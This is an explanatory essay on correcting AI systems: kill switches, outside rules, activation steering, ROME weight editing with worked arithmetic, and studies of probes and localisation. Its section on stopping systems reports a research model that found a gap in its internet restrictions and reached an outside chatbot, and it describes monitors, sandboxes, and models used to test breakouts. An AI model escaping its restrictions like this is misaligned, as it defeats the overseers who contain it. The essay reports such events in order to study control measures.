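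| Return to an earlier version | Whoever kept a copy | Minutes to hours | Everything that changed since | Reload the newer version |

### Stopping the system and rejecting an output

Stopping a system can be hard when a large developer's researchers run many separate jobs with code that changes often. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

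In November the company introduced a central system called Control Room, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job gets an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To end a job, a monitoring system has Control Room mark the job's number as terminated, and the job gets no further output. This works even if the job's code is faulty, because that code does not have to carry out a command. If Control Room breaks down, no job gets any output. A stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions briefly to handle the number of requests.

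People may need far longer to decide on a stop than to carry it out. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. This allows about fifty times as long for the decision as for the stop.

A stopped system can usually be restarted, but stopping it interrupts its useful work and does not reverse what it has already done. Herrmann observes that when a restart is slow and costly, people tend to avoid an emergency stop and let a faulty process run. The largest stops affect a whole product. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recounts that OpenAI paused training and held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

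Rejecting an output affects only one case and requires no technical skill, but it has to happen before the output takes effect. Suppose a warehouse program generates an order for goods, and another program then chooses a supplier and schedules the transport. A clerk who sees the order before the second program acts can cancel it or change the quantity. Otherwise, the goods may be on their way before anyone notices a mistake. Clerks also need permission, the third item on Bau's list. Herrmann expects that many employees will dare to reject a program's maintenance request only if their organisation protects such decisions.

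### Changing the input and adding outside rules

Everyone who uses a system can change its input. Herrmann's driver could stand between the car and the tree, so that the sensors register an obstacle and the car turns sooner. Changing the input is more powerful with language models because their input includes instructions. A doctor can ask a model to consider rarer causes, which affects one conversation. The company that deploys the model can put the same request in instructions that precede every conversation, which affects all its users from their next message.

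Standing instructions often include a few worked examples from which the model picks up a pattern. Orgad and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues that used influence functions to identify which examples helped and which did harm. An engineer can then delete the harmful ones without changing the weights. Orgad and colleagues also cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than methods that work on activations, so it makes sense to try a new instruction first.

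An outside rule is ordinary code that checks what enters or leaves the model, or limits what the model can reach. Engineers can read, test and delete it, so it is accessible in a way that the network is not. A hospital using the imagined fracture classifier could add a rule that sends every small child's X-ray to a radiologist, whatever the classifier's answer. OpenAI uses much more elaborate restrictions on models in training. Its sandboxes limit what a model can do on a computer, and further barriers cut the whole group of computers off from the internet. The company also tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

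A rule covers only cases that someone anticipated and that the software can recognise. The hospital's rule does nothing for a child whose age is missing from the record, and the model that reached the chatbot did so in a way that OpenAI's restrictions did not cover. The original fault also remains in the network, so the classifier will miss the same fractures in children if another hospital uses it without the rule.

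### Steering activations

Inside a language model, each word (or part of a word) has a long list of activations that the layers update in turn. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to these activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, v for the direction, and α for the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from whatever the direction represents. The software repeats the addition for every word the model writes. The weights don't change, so steering takes far less compute than retraining, as *VIAS* (2026) notes.

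Engineers commonly find v by subtracting one average from another, a method set out by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. They run the model on examples of a behaviour and on examples of its opposite, and record the activations at the chosen layer:

v = (average of h with the behaviour) − (average of h with its opposite)

Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for polite replies and (1, 2) for rude ones. The difference is v = (2, −1). Adding v with a strength of 0.5 changes the activations (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), a step toward politeness.

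*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares several variants. One uses a single pair of prompts and adds the direction at only one position in the text. Another changes only selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. Engineers can also take a direction from a tool that splits activations into interpretable features, like the one in AuditBench. Anthropic did this in May 2024 with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, adding it at every word and letting the public try the result for 24 hours. The chatbot mentioned the bridge in its answer to any question, as Lee (2024) recounts in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*.

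Golden Gate Claude was a joke, but the same thing can happen when engineers try to correct a fault. A direction that makes a model more cautious about medicines is also applied when somebody asks for a recipe. The right strength is hard to choose too. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that many studies have found the effect highly sensitive to strength, and that one strength often doesn't suit all inputs. To test a direction, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) always used the model's most likely next word, so that chance played no part, and included a run with α = 0 to check whether anything other than steering had changed the responses.

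Two directions can also be nearly the same. If the directions for honesty and bluntness were both close to (1, 0), engineers could not increase one and reduce the other, because any combination of the two would lie along the same line.

Instead of adding a direction, engineers can scale some activations, set them to zero, or replace them with activations from another text. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ahsan and colleagues replaced a model's internal representation of a patient with one associated with men. The text changed from "Ms." to "Mr.", as one would expect, but the model's answer about whether the patient was at risk of depression also changed from yes to no.

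Such side effects depend partly on how many jobs each unit has. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that most units in large language models have one main job. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, reports that a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B put the share at roughly 90%, counting a unit's positive and negative activations separately. If this is right, engineers who switch off a unit are less likely to lose something unrelated. The company whose tag-detecting units also detected metal plates had such a loss. But many of the units with one main job also have smaller, related jobs, which switching them off would still disrupt.

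### Editing weights

When Bau's laboratory changed the instrument that a model associates with Miles Davis, it altered the weights themselves. The method, ROME, comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It concerns one table of weights, or matrix, in one of the model's middle layers. This matrix W turns one list of numbers into another. Meng and colleagues treat it as a memory, in which the incoming list is a key that identifies a subject and the outgoing list is a value that holds what the model recalls about it:

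Wk = v

Suppose an engineer wants the model to place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. She first needs the key, which varies slightly with the text before the name, so she runs the model on about 50 short random texts ending in "Space Needle" and averages the keys. Then she searches for a new value that makes the model answer "Paris" when she inserts it at that layer. The search also penalises values that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", because the model should still describe it as a tower.

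Finally she changes the matrix so that the key leads to the new value. Write k* for the key, v* for the new value and Ŵ for the edited matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the value she wants and the value the matrix gives now. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. C is the key covariance, which measures how often the model uses keys in each direction, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. This is a rank-one edit because the added matrix is the product of one column and one row. Of all the matrices that give exactly the new value for k*, Ŵ changes the other stored values least, measured by the sum of the squared changes.

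### A small edit worked by hand

A two-by-two matrix is enough to show how this works. Let W be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which returns every key unchanged. Let C also be the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula. The engineer wants the key (1, 0) to give the value (0, 1).

At the moment (1, 0) gives (1, 0), so the difference is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The denominator is (1, 0)·(1, 0) = 1, so Λ is also (−1, 1). The matrix to add is the column (−1, 1) times the row (1, 0), which has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The edited matrix is therefore:

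Ŵ = rows (0, 0) and (1, 1)

To apply it, she multiplies each row by the key and adds up the products. The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), as she wanted. But the key (0.6, 0.8), which she never meant to change, gives

(0 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8, 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) = (0, 1.4)

instead of (0.6, 0.8). In general, an edit of this kind moves the value for any key k by the overlap between k and k*, times Λ. The overlap is the sum of the products of their entries, here 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. The side effect grows in proportion:

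| Key | Overlap with (1, 0) | Value before | Value after | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | (0.28, 0.96) | (0, 1.24) | 0.40 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | 0.85 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |

The covariance can reduce this damage. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that C⁻¹ weakens the edit in directions where the model has many keys and strengthens it where there are few. Suppose the model uses the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each, and (0.6, 0.8) nine times. Then C has rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), and C⁻¹k* is (0.676, −0.432). With the new edit, (1, 0) still gives (0, 1), and the common key (0.6, 0.8) gives about (0.51, 0.89), which is much closer to its old value. The total disturbance is smaller, but the edit now alters a rarely used fact,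 because the key (0, 1), which the first edit left alone, gives about (0.64, 0.36).

Real keys have thousands of numbers, so many more keys can exist with little overlap. The keys of related subjects, such as two towers in the same city, probably overlap more than those of unrelated subjects. An engineer checking an edit should therefore look at related subjects first, and should include both rare and common ones.

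Editing and steering are closely related. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a rank-one change to the weights amounts to steering with a strength that depends on the input. The hand-worked edit adds the direction (−1, 1) at full strength for the key (1, 0), at strength 0.6 for (0.6, 0.8), and not at all for (0, 1). Ordinary steering would add it at the same strength for all three keys.

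An engineer can undo an edit by subtracting the matrix she added, provided she kept a record of it. If she has since made other edits to the same weight matrix, subtracting the first may disrupt them, because she calculated them with the first in place. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the simple form of the added matrix can also help investigators find which layer someone else has edited.

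ROME changes one fact at a time and only in one direction. A model that has learned to place the Space Needle in Paris won't necessarily mention it when someone asks for the sights of Paris. Related methods can make broader changes. To correct the image generator that drew doctors as men, Bau's group searched along the line between the values for male and female doctors for one that gave an even mix. In *Resilience and Interpretability*, Bau reported correcting dozens of professions at once and removing the styles of hundreds of artists who were worried about copyright.

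### Retraining, and going back

In retraining, engineers change the examples and let the training program find new weights, as Plumb and colleagues did when they added photographs of rackets without players. Engineers don't need to know where in the network the fault is, but they can't choose what else the network learns from the same examples. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes the usual process as guess-and-check, in which engineers train, evaluate, adjust something and train again. It gives the hypothetical example of a model that learns from maths solutions written in the style of a pirate, and starts to talk like a pirate as well as getting better at maths.

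Goodfire wants engineers to be able to accept the first lesson and refuse the second. Just blocking the pirate direction each time training adjusts the weights does not work, because the model learns another way to represent pirate speech. The company says it has algorithms that avoid this problem, so far for relatively simple behaviours. Its optimism is unsurprising, since it was founded to develop and sell such techniques. It also concedes that in the pirate case engineers could simply write new solutions in ordinary English.

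A compromise between editing and full retraining is to let the training program change only some of the weights. Zhang and colleagues write this as

θ′ = θ + M ⊙ Δθ

where θ stands for all the old weights, Δθ for the changes that training would make, and M for a list with a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for each that may not. The sign ⊙ means that each change is multiplied by its own 1 or 0. Engineers also set two goals for the training, to produce the new behaviour and to keep the old behaviour on a separate set of examples. The result depends on whether they picked the right weights and on whether those examples include whatever might break.

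Nobody can work out the old weights from the new ones alone, so anyone who retrains a network should keep a copy. With the copy, going back is quick. It removes everything that the update did, good and bad, as with the company that reinstated last month's fracture classifier. Engineers can also go back partway. The difference between the two sets of weights,

d = W_new − W_old

is what Zhang and colleagues call a task vector when the new weights come from training for a particular task. Subtracting all of d from the new weights gives exactly the old model, and subtracting half of it gives a model in between. If there have been other updates since, engineers can try subtracting d from the latest weights to remove only one stage of training, but the later stages may have built on it.

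Someone who has downloaded a model can keep the old version for as long as they like, but people who use a model over the internet can choose only from the versions the company still offers.

### Systems built to be changed

Developers can also design a network from the start to be easier to correct. The best-known example is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. The original version estimates a set of concepts and then computes its answer as a weighted sum of those estimates.

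Imagine a fracture classifier of this kind with three concepts, each between 0 and 1: a dark line in the bone (L), swelling (S) and a growth plate (G). It reports a fracture if the score is above zero:

score = 4L + 2S − 5G − 1

For a 50-year-old man, the classifier estimates L = 0.9, S = 0.5 and G = 0.8. The score is 3.6 + 1 − 4 − 1 = −0.4, so it reports no fracture. The radiologist sees that it has mistaken the dark line for a growth plate, which a man of this age no longer has. She sets G to 0, the score rises to 3.6, and the classifier reports a fracture.

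This is an override, and the classifier may make the same mistake with the next patient. A developer could try changing the −5 to −3, which would have produced the right answer for this man without an override. But for a child with a bruised wrist and a normal growth plate (G = 1, with L and S the same as before), the change would raise the score from −1.4 to 0.6, causing a false alarm. The developer can predict this with simple arithmetic, whereas with an ordinary network she would have to discover it by testing. A better repair would be to train the first part of the network to estimate G more accurately.

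To build such a model, developers need training examples with the right answer for every concept as well as for the final diagnosis. The number for each concept must also represent only that concept. During training, the number for swelling may also come to encode other useful information, such as which hospital took the image, a problem researchers call leakage. A radiologist who corrected that number would then also change information she could not see.

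Writing text with a handful of concepts is harder than detecting a fracture, so the language-model versions change the design. *Chat-CBM* (2025) still sorts inputs into classes, but replaces the weighted sum with a language model that takes the concepts as words. A user can correct a concept, add a missing one, remove one, or give advice on how to reason about them. This allows many more kinds of correction, but people can no longer work out a correction's effect by hand. *Concept Layers* (2025) inserts layers of named concepts into an existing language model, so developers don't have to train a new one.

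The most ambitious version is Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. One of them is Julius Adebayo, who led the earlier studies of whether people can find faults with heatmaps. An automatic system labelled more than a trillion words and word parts of training text with over 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses its words, it splits its activations into three parts:

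h = k + u + ε

Here k is the contribution of the named concepts, u is the contribution of a much larger number of unnamed concepts that the model learned by itself, and ε is the remainder. Since the last step is again a weighted sum, the developers can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered the score of each possible word.

People can change a concept in two ways. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which tested the model on medical cases, replaced the model's estimates of concepts with chosen values, much as the radiologist did. Madsen and colleagues instead add the concept's direction to the activations in several layers. Their claim that this kind of control is not possible in other existing models is hard to reconcile with the earlier work on steering that they cite. Steerling-8B differs in that it already has a direction for each concept and uses it to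 produce text, whereas other researchers have to estimate a direction after training.

Suppressing a concept is less straightforward. Subtracting the direction for academic publishing makes words such as "journal" less likely, but it raises the score of any word that points the opposite way. In one test these included "problem" and "breakpoints", which have nothing to do with publishing. The developers therefore lower the scores of words that the concept favours and leave the rest alone:

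new score = old score − s · max(0, a)

Here a is how much the concept raises the word's score, and s is the strength of the suppression. If a is 2 for one word and −1 for another, and s is 1.5, the first score falls by 3 and the second doesn't change. Without the limit at zero, the second would rise by 1.5.

The loss of capability that developers have often assumed comes with such a design was small in a comparison of models with and without the concepts, and it did not grow with the size of the model. In a less direct comparison, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

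All these changes to concepts leave the weights unchanged. To repair a fault, engineers might want to know which training text caused it, and Steerling-8B can retrieve training passages that resemble a given output. But Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is only a proxy for influence, so deleting those passages and retraining might not remove the fault.

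## Why finding where a behaviour sits does not give control of it

To steer or edit a network, engineers need to know where to intervene, but finding the activations or weights that carry a behaviour, a step called localisation, does not always let them correct it. Researchers have repeatedly read a piece of information from a network with great accuracy and then failed to correct the behaviour that seemed to depend on it. Locating a behaviour and then making the change there does sometimes work, and this approach is reflected in the title of the survey by Zhang and colleagues, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

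### A state that people can read but not change

Rudolf Kalman introduced exact terms for this problem in control engineering around 1960. A system is observable if people can work out its complete internal state from its outputs over some period. It is controllable if they can bring it from any state to any other by choosing its inputs. A system can have either property without the other.

Imagine two rooms that exchange no heat. They are x₁ and x₂ degrees warmer than the air outside. Each hour the first room keeps 90% of its extra warmth and the second keeps 80%. The only heater is in the first room and adds u degrees an hour, and the only gauge shows the sum of x₁ and x₂. In the usual notation:

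x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

y(t) = C·x(t)

Here A is the matrix with 0.9 and 0.8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, B = (1, 0), C = (1, 1), and y is the gauge reading.

Suppose the heater is off. The gauge shows 8, and an hour later it shows 6.7. Then x₁ + x₂ = 8 and 0.9x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 6.7, which gives x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5. Two readings are always enough because the rooms cool at different rates. The general test for a system with two states is whether the matrix with rows C and CA has a determinant other than zero:

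1 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.9 = −0.1

So the system is observable. The test for controllability uses B and AB in the same way. These are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0), and the determinant is 1 × 0 − 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the system is not controllable. The second room cools from 5 degrees to 4, 3.2 and then 2.56, however the heater is used. If the water pipes are in that room, knowing its exact temperature might help someone decide when to drain them, but it won't help anyone warm them.

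A neural network differs from the rooms in that an engineer with full access can set any activation to any value. But she has to know which values to choose, and practical methods allow only a few kinds of change, such as adding one fixed direction to the activations.

In a network, a representation may be easy to read and easy to change even though the output doesn't depend on it. One example is the representation of ambiguity in agents that asked needless questions. When Zavattari and colleagues changed it in Qwen2.5-3B, they stopped at most 1 of 74 such questions.

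### Tracing a fact and editing it

Doubts about localisation in language models go back to a 2023 paper by Peter Hase and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* ROME, the method used to make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, came with a way of choosing which layer to edit, called causal tracing. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers add noise to the input until the model stops giving the right answer, then restore the original activations one layer at a time. The layer that best brings the answer back is taken to store the fact.

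Hase and colleagues tested whether edits to a fact worked best in the layers that tracing picked out. They found that tracing gave no useful guidance on which layer to edit, and that edits to other layers could also change the fact.

Tracing and editing can succeed at different layers because tracing identifies where the old information is enough to recover the old answer, while editing requires a place where new information will produce a new one. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers use. If layer 5 adds 3 points to the score for Seattle, an engineer can leave it alone and make layer 8 add 10 points for Paris. A successful edit is therefore not good evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

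### An attempt to correct missed emergencies

In March 2026, Sanjay Basu and colleagues tested the whole plan on a medical task in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave two language models 400 messages and notes about patients, 144 of which described a hazard such as a drug interaction or a child's overdose. The models had to say whether anyone needed to act, and a program counted a reply as an alarm if it contained phrases such as "call 911" or "same day". Steerling-8B, the model with built-in concepts, detected 51 of the hazards, and Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model, detected 65.

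The researchers then trained probes to tell hazards from harmless cases using Qwen's activations. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen hazard a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing would give 50%.

The information could be read from the models, and the researchers tried four ways of getting the models to act on it. In Steerling-8B, they set the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard to chosen values. In Qwen, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into interpretable features, and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their typical level in detected cases. The other two methods added a direction to Qwen's activations, calculated by subtracting the average activation for missed hazards from the average for detected ones. These two differed mainly in the layer they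 changed, 22 or 23, so it would be fairer to count three methods in total.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: random features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
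| Qwen: direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

(The counts for Steerling-8B cover only the 132 hazards in cases that a physician wrote for the study.)

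Only strong steering helped. At its best it gained a net 15 cases and left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers had no computing time left to test a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, the layer-23 direction gained 10 cases while a random one lost 6, so the layer-23 direction probably did carry relevant information.

Even the gain of 15 may be an overestimate, because the researchers derived the direction from the same hazards they tested it on. A direction that simply makes a model more likely to say "call 911" would also correct some misses but cause false alarms, and the comparison doesn't count those because it leaves out the harmless cases.

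We can learn little about concepts from the Steerling-8B result, because the model could hardly do the task. It raised an alarm for 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. Ignoring the messages and redrawing every answer at random, with a 36% chance of an alarm (the model's rate on the physician's hazards), would correct 36% of the misses and lose 64% of the detected hazards. Setting random concepts to zero had a similar effect, correcting 31% and losing 62%, so the interventions may have done little more than change the model's guesses at random.

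I would also not make much of the zeros for Qwen's features.

The tool had learned only from the text of these 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at a time, which is not very sparse. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But none of the outputs they saw changed, even with the features at twice their typical level. Rebuilding activations with an imperfect tool would normally alter a few replies, so a technical fault is hard to rule out.

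### Did the model know about the hazards?

Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen knew about the hazards but failed to act on its knowledge. They subtract the 45.1% of hazards that Qwen detected from the probe's score of 98.2% and report a gap of 53 percentage points, but these two figures measure different things. The probe was right in 96% of cases and Qwen's replies in 70%. Part of the gap also arose because the program that counted alarms overlooked replies such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, the program counted 105 of the 144 hazards as detected, or 73%.

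There is also a problem with the cases. A physician wrote half of them, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. The physician's half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A probe that recognised only where a text came from would have an AUROC of

(1 + 132/144 − 68/256) / 2 ≈ 0.83

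where 68 is the number of harmless cases that the physician wrote. The obvious check is to test the probe within each half separately, and the study doesn't report one.

There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 ways to pair a hazard with a harmless case, and an AUROC of 98.2% means that the probe put fewer than 700 of these pairs in the wrong order. Even if all of the errors were among the 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs from the physician's half, the probe would have ordered roughly 92% of those pairs correctly, so it did much more than recognise the source. For the real messages, the same calculation guarantees only about 70%, and the figure would be hard to measure well with just 12 hazards among them.

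It is more doubtful whether the probe was reading the model's knowledge. The AUROC was already 96% at the earliest layer, before the model had processed the text much, so words like "overdose" may have been nearly enough to predict the labels. The probe was also trained on the doctors' labels, which the model was never given. In a separate study by Zavattari and colleagues, a simple classifier that used only the content of the prompt predicted Qwen's decisions with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, almost as well as a probe of Qwen's activations. They therefore did not count the ability to read decisions from activations as a finding in itself.

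A hospital could still use such a probe. Basu and colleagues suggest running it alongside the model and having a person review any case where the probe indicates a hazard but the model has raised no alarm. The person could then override the model without needing to control its internal workings. The hospital would first have to test the probe on its own patients' messages.

### A transplant that worked and a direction that did not

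Showing that a location affects the behaviour is better evidence than a probe's score, but it may not be enough either. In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) studied a very small language model, with 25.7 million weights, that answered questions about cause and effect in invented worlds. Some of these worlds had misleading data. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, those who take it may die more often even though it saves lives. The model's answers followed the misleading correlation, although a probe could read the true causal structure from its activations.

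Xun set the criteria for success before collecting the data. The first experiment replaced activations in the middle layers, at the positions of the misleading observations, with activations from a matching run without the problem. At the best location, this changed the answers on average 89% as much as removing the observations did. The location was right, at least for the 48 of 608 worlds that met the test's conditions.

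In practice nobody would have the matching run, so Xun built a detector to decide when the model needed help and a steering direction to provide it. In calibration the detector raised no false alarms and caught half of the cases that needed help. In the final test it fired on about 7% of the answers that needed no help and on none of the 2,400 that did. Xun at first thought this result meant that steering was useless, but then found from the records that steering had never been switched on for the answers that needed it.

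Xun then removed the detector and steered every answer. To measure the effect, the study fitted a line to the model's answers:

answer ≈ a × true effect + b

A perfect model would have a = 1 and b = 0. The number b measures a constant bias towards the misleading correlation, and Xun required it to fall to 0.08 or less.

| Steering strength | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
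| 1 | 0.57 | 0.26 |

In a world where the true effect is −0.3, the line gives 0.82 × (−0.3) + 0.38 ≈ 0.13 without steering and about 0.09 with full steering. Steering moves the answer towards the true effect but leaves it with the wrong sign. Of the 27 worlds with a negative effect, the model got the sign wrong in 25 before steering and in 21 afterwards. Computing a separate direction for each question made almost no difference.

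Xun concludes that no single direction at this location can correct the bias. Testing only two steering strengths is weak evidence for that, since b was still falling at the higher one. But a was falling too, so stronger steering might remove the bias only by making the model less sensitive to the true effect. Control theory helps explain the contrast with the transplant, which set many activations to values that suited the particular world. Steering could push them only along one line, like a heater in one of two rooms.

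### Trying a small dose

If a good location doesn't guarantee success, engineers need another way to predict it. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, looked for one using 3,000 questions from nine public collections. For each question they computed several steering directions in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and applied them at different strengths. They measured how far the model preferred one answer to another:

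m = log P(desired answer) − log P(contrasting answer)

An effect counted as clean if m moved in the intended direction by more than a threshold set from random directions, without comparable damage to related questions or general knowledge. The best method had a clean effect at one or more of the strengths tested for only 12.3% of the questions, compared with 8.9% for random directions.

Jing and colleagues next tried to predict which interventions would have a clean effect. On a subset of 500 questions, the model's initial preferences and basic facts about the method and layer gave an AUROC of 0.67. Adding measures of localisation, such as how well the activations separated the two answers, left it at 0.67. Adding the model's response to a very weak version of the same steering raised it to 0.78. In two other models, localisation added at most 0.03, and adding the response to weak steering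 again brought the AUROC to about 0.77.

This takes little effort to put into practice. In a trial with 100 questions, a program tried steering the model at two low strengths, then either chose a strength or left the model alone. It left the model alone about 40% of the time. It damaged answers to related questions in about 2% of cases, compared with 5% to 6% for a fixed strength. But the gain over not steering was tiny, and when the model wrote freely, a change in m did not reliably turn a wrong answer into a right one. The method is more useful for avoiding bad interventions than for finding good ones.

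### A good place to steer and a bad place to train

Zavattari and colleagues had more success in steering. Steering along the representation of ambiguity had no effect, but they also found a direction for the decision to ask a question. They pushed the activations at one layer along this direction, somewhat past the value typical of a model about to act. This turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into actions across the five model families. Random directions almost never did so, but the researchers tested them only with a weaker push. With that weaker push, the real direction worked on 12% to 20% of the questions in four families and 75% in the fifth, still clearly more than the random directions.

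They then built a correction for Qwen2.5-3B that intervened only when the probes indicated that the request was clear and the model was about to ask a question anyway. In three runs of 200 requests each, failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. Instructing the model not to ask unnecessary questions made the results slightly worse. The correction also made the model act without asking on a few more of the ambiguous requests (in one run 11 instead of 8, out of about 100), which matters because sending the wrong draft can be worse than asking a needless question.

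To make the correction permanent, the researchers trained a small set of added weights on examples of the right behaviour. In one version they trained only the layers around the place where steering had worked, and in the other they trained all layers. A run passed if it greatly reduced the need for supervision while keeping the model's useful questions and general abilities:

| Model | Located layers only | All layers |
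|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | passed 3 of 3 | passed 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Training the layers where the behaviour was located passed in 4 of 13 runs, while ordinary training of all layers passed in 9. After the localised training, Gemma stopped asking questions entirely, even when one was needed.

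A further experiment on gemma suggests why. With three layers to train, the model could not learn the corrections. With 8 to 12 layers, it learned never to ask. It needed 18 of its 26 layers to learn to ask when the request was unclear and act when it was clear. One layer may be enough to reverse a decision, but the model needs more to learn when to reverse it. This does not explain Qwen2.5-3B, which learned the distinction with 8 of its 36 layers. The researchers wrote down two rules in advance for predicting which models would respond to localised training, and both failed.

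### Corrections that started from the inside

Researchers have also used findings from inside a network to repair it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell nurses from professors by their biographies. Every nurse in the training data was a woman and every professor a man, so gender was a spurious signal. The researchers split the network's activations into features, looked at what the influential ones responded to, and switched off those related to gender. The classifier became much better at recognising professions in biographies where gender was no guide, without being retrained on such biographies.

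Barez and colleagues describe another method, PISCES, which removes a model's knowledge of a chosen subject, such as biological toxins. It finds features associated with the subject, identifies the weights that write those features into the activations, and rewrites these weights with the features reversed. According to the review, accuracy on the subject fell almost to chance, while the model kept its general abilities better than with competing methods. Barez and colleagues also report that newer editing methods, including AlphaEdit, have far fewer side effects than ROME.

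Removing something from a model, as Marks and colleagues and PISCES did, is probably easier than getting a model to use information it has but does not use, as Basu and Xun tried to do. When engineers switch off the features for gender, the rest of the classifier can already recognise a nurse. But to make Qwen raise an alarm, they have to connect the information to the right action, and only in the right cases.

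Engineers can also reverse the usual order by using an edit to find where a behaviour sits. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and compared its internal features before and after. They then activated the new features in the original model to see whether they favoured Rome. Over 24 such edits, the top 5% of these features raised the score of the new answer by 9.98 points, compared with 5.90 for an equal number chosen by their influence on the answer. The two selections suppressed the old answer about equally well. The tool that identifies the features was less accurate on the edited model, which makes the comparison less precise.

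### Comparing with simpler methods

A method that works from inside a model may not be worth using if a written instruction works better. Instructions often did work better on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues in which the task is to make a model write about a given concept. Wu and colleagues also tested how well methods detect a concept from a model's activations. Simple methods that use activations were best at detection but not at control, while sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either.

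AxBench may favour prompting, because developers train models to follow instructions and it is easy to ask a model to write about a given subject. A fault that persists despite instructions is a harder test of prompting. The needless questions were such a fault, though Zavattari and colleagues tried only one instruction on one small model. Barez and colleagues add that models follow instructions less reliably in long conversations, and that attackers can get around those instructions.

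Orgad and colleagues judge interpretability research by the actions it makes possible, and they want comparisons like these to become standard across the field. They count only actions that people would not have taken otherwise and that serve some other goal, such as making a model safer. They rate the work by how concretely it specifies the action and how well it demonstrates the benefit. A successful method should beat prompting and further training, work in varied settings, and leave the model's other abilities intact.

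By this standard, the runtime correction for needless questions does rather well. It specifies exactly when to intervene, it worked on new requests, it worked better than an instruction, and its side effects were counted. It has not been tried outside a toy environment. Using the hazard probe as an alarm for human reviewers is a concrete proposal, but nobody has tested it.

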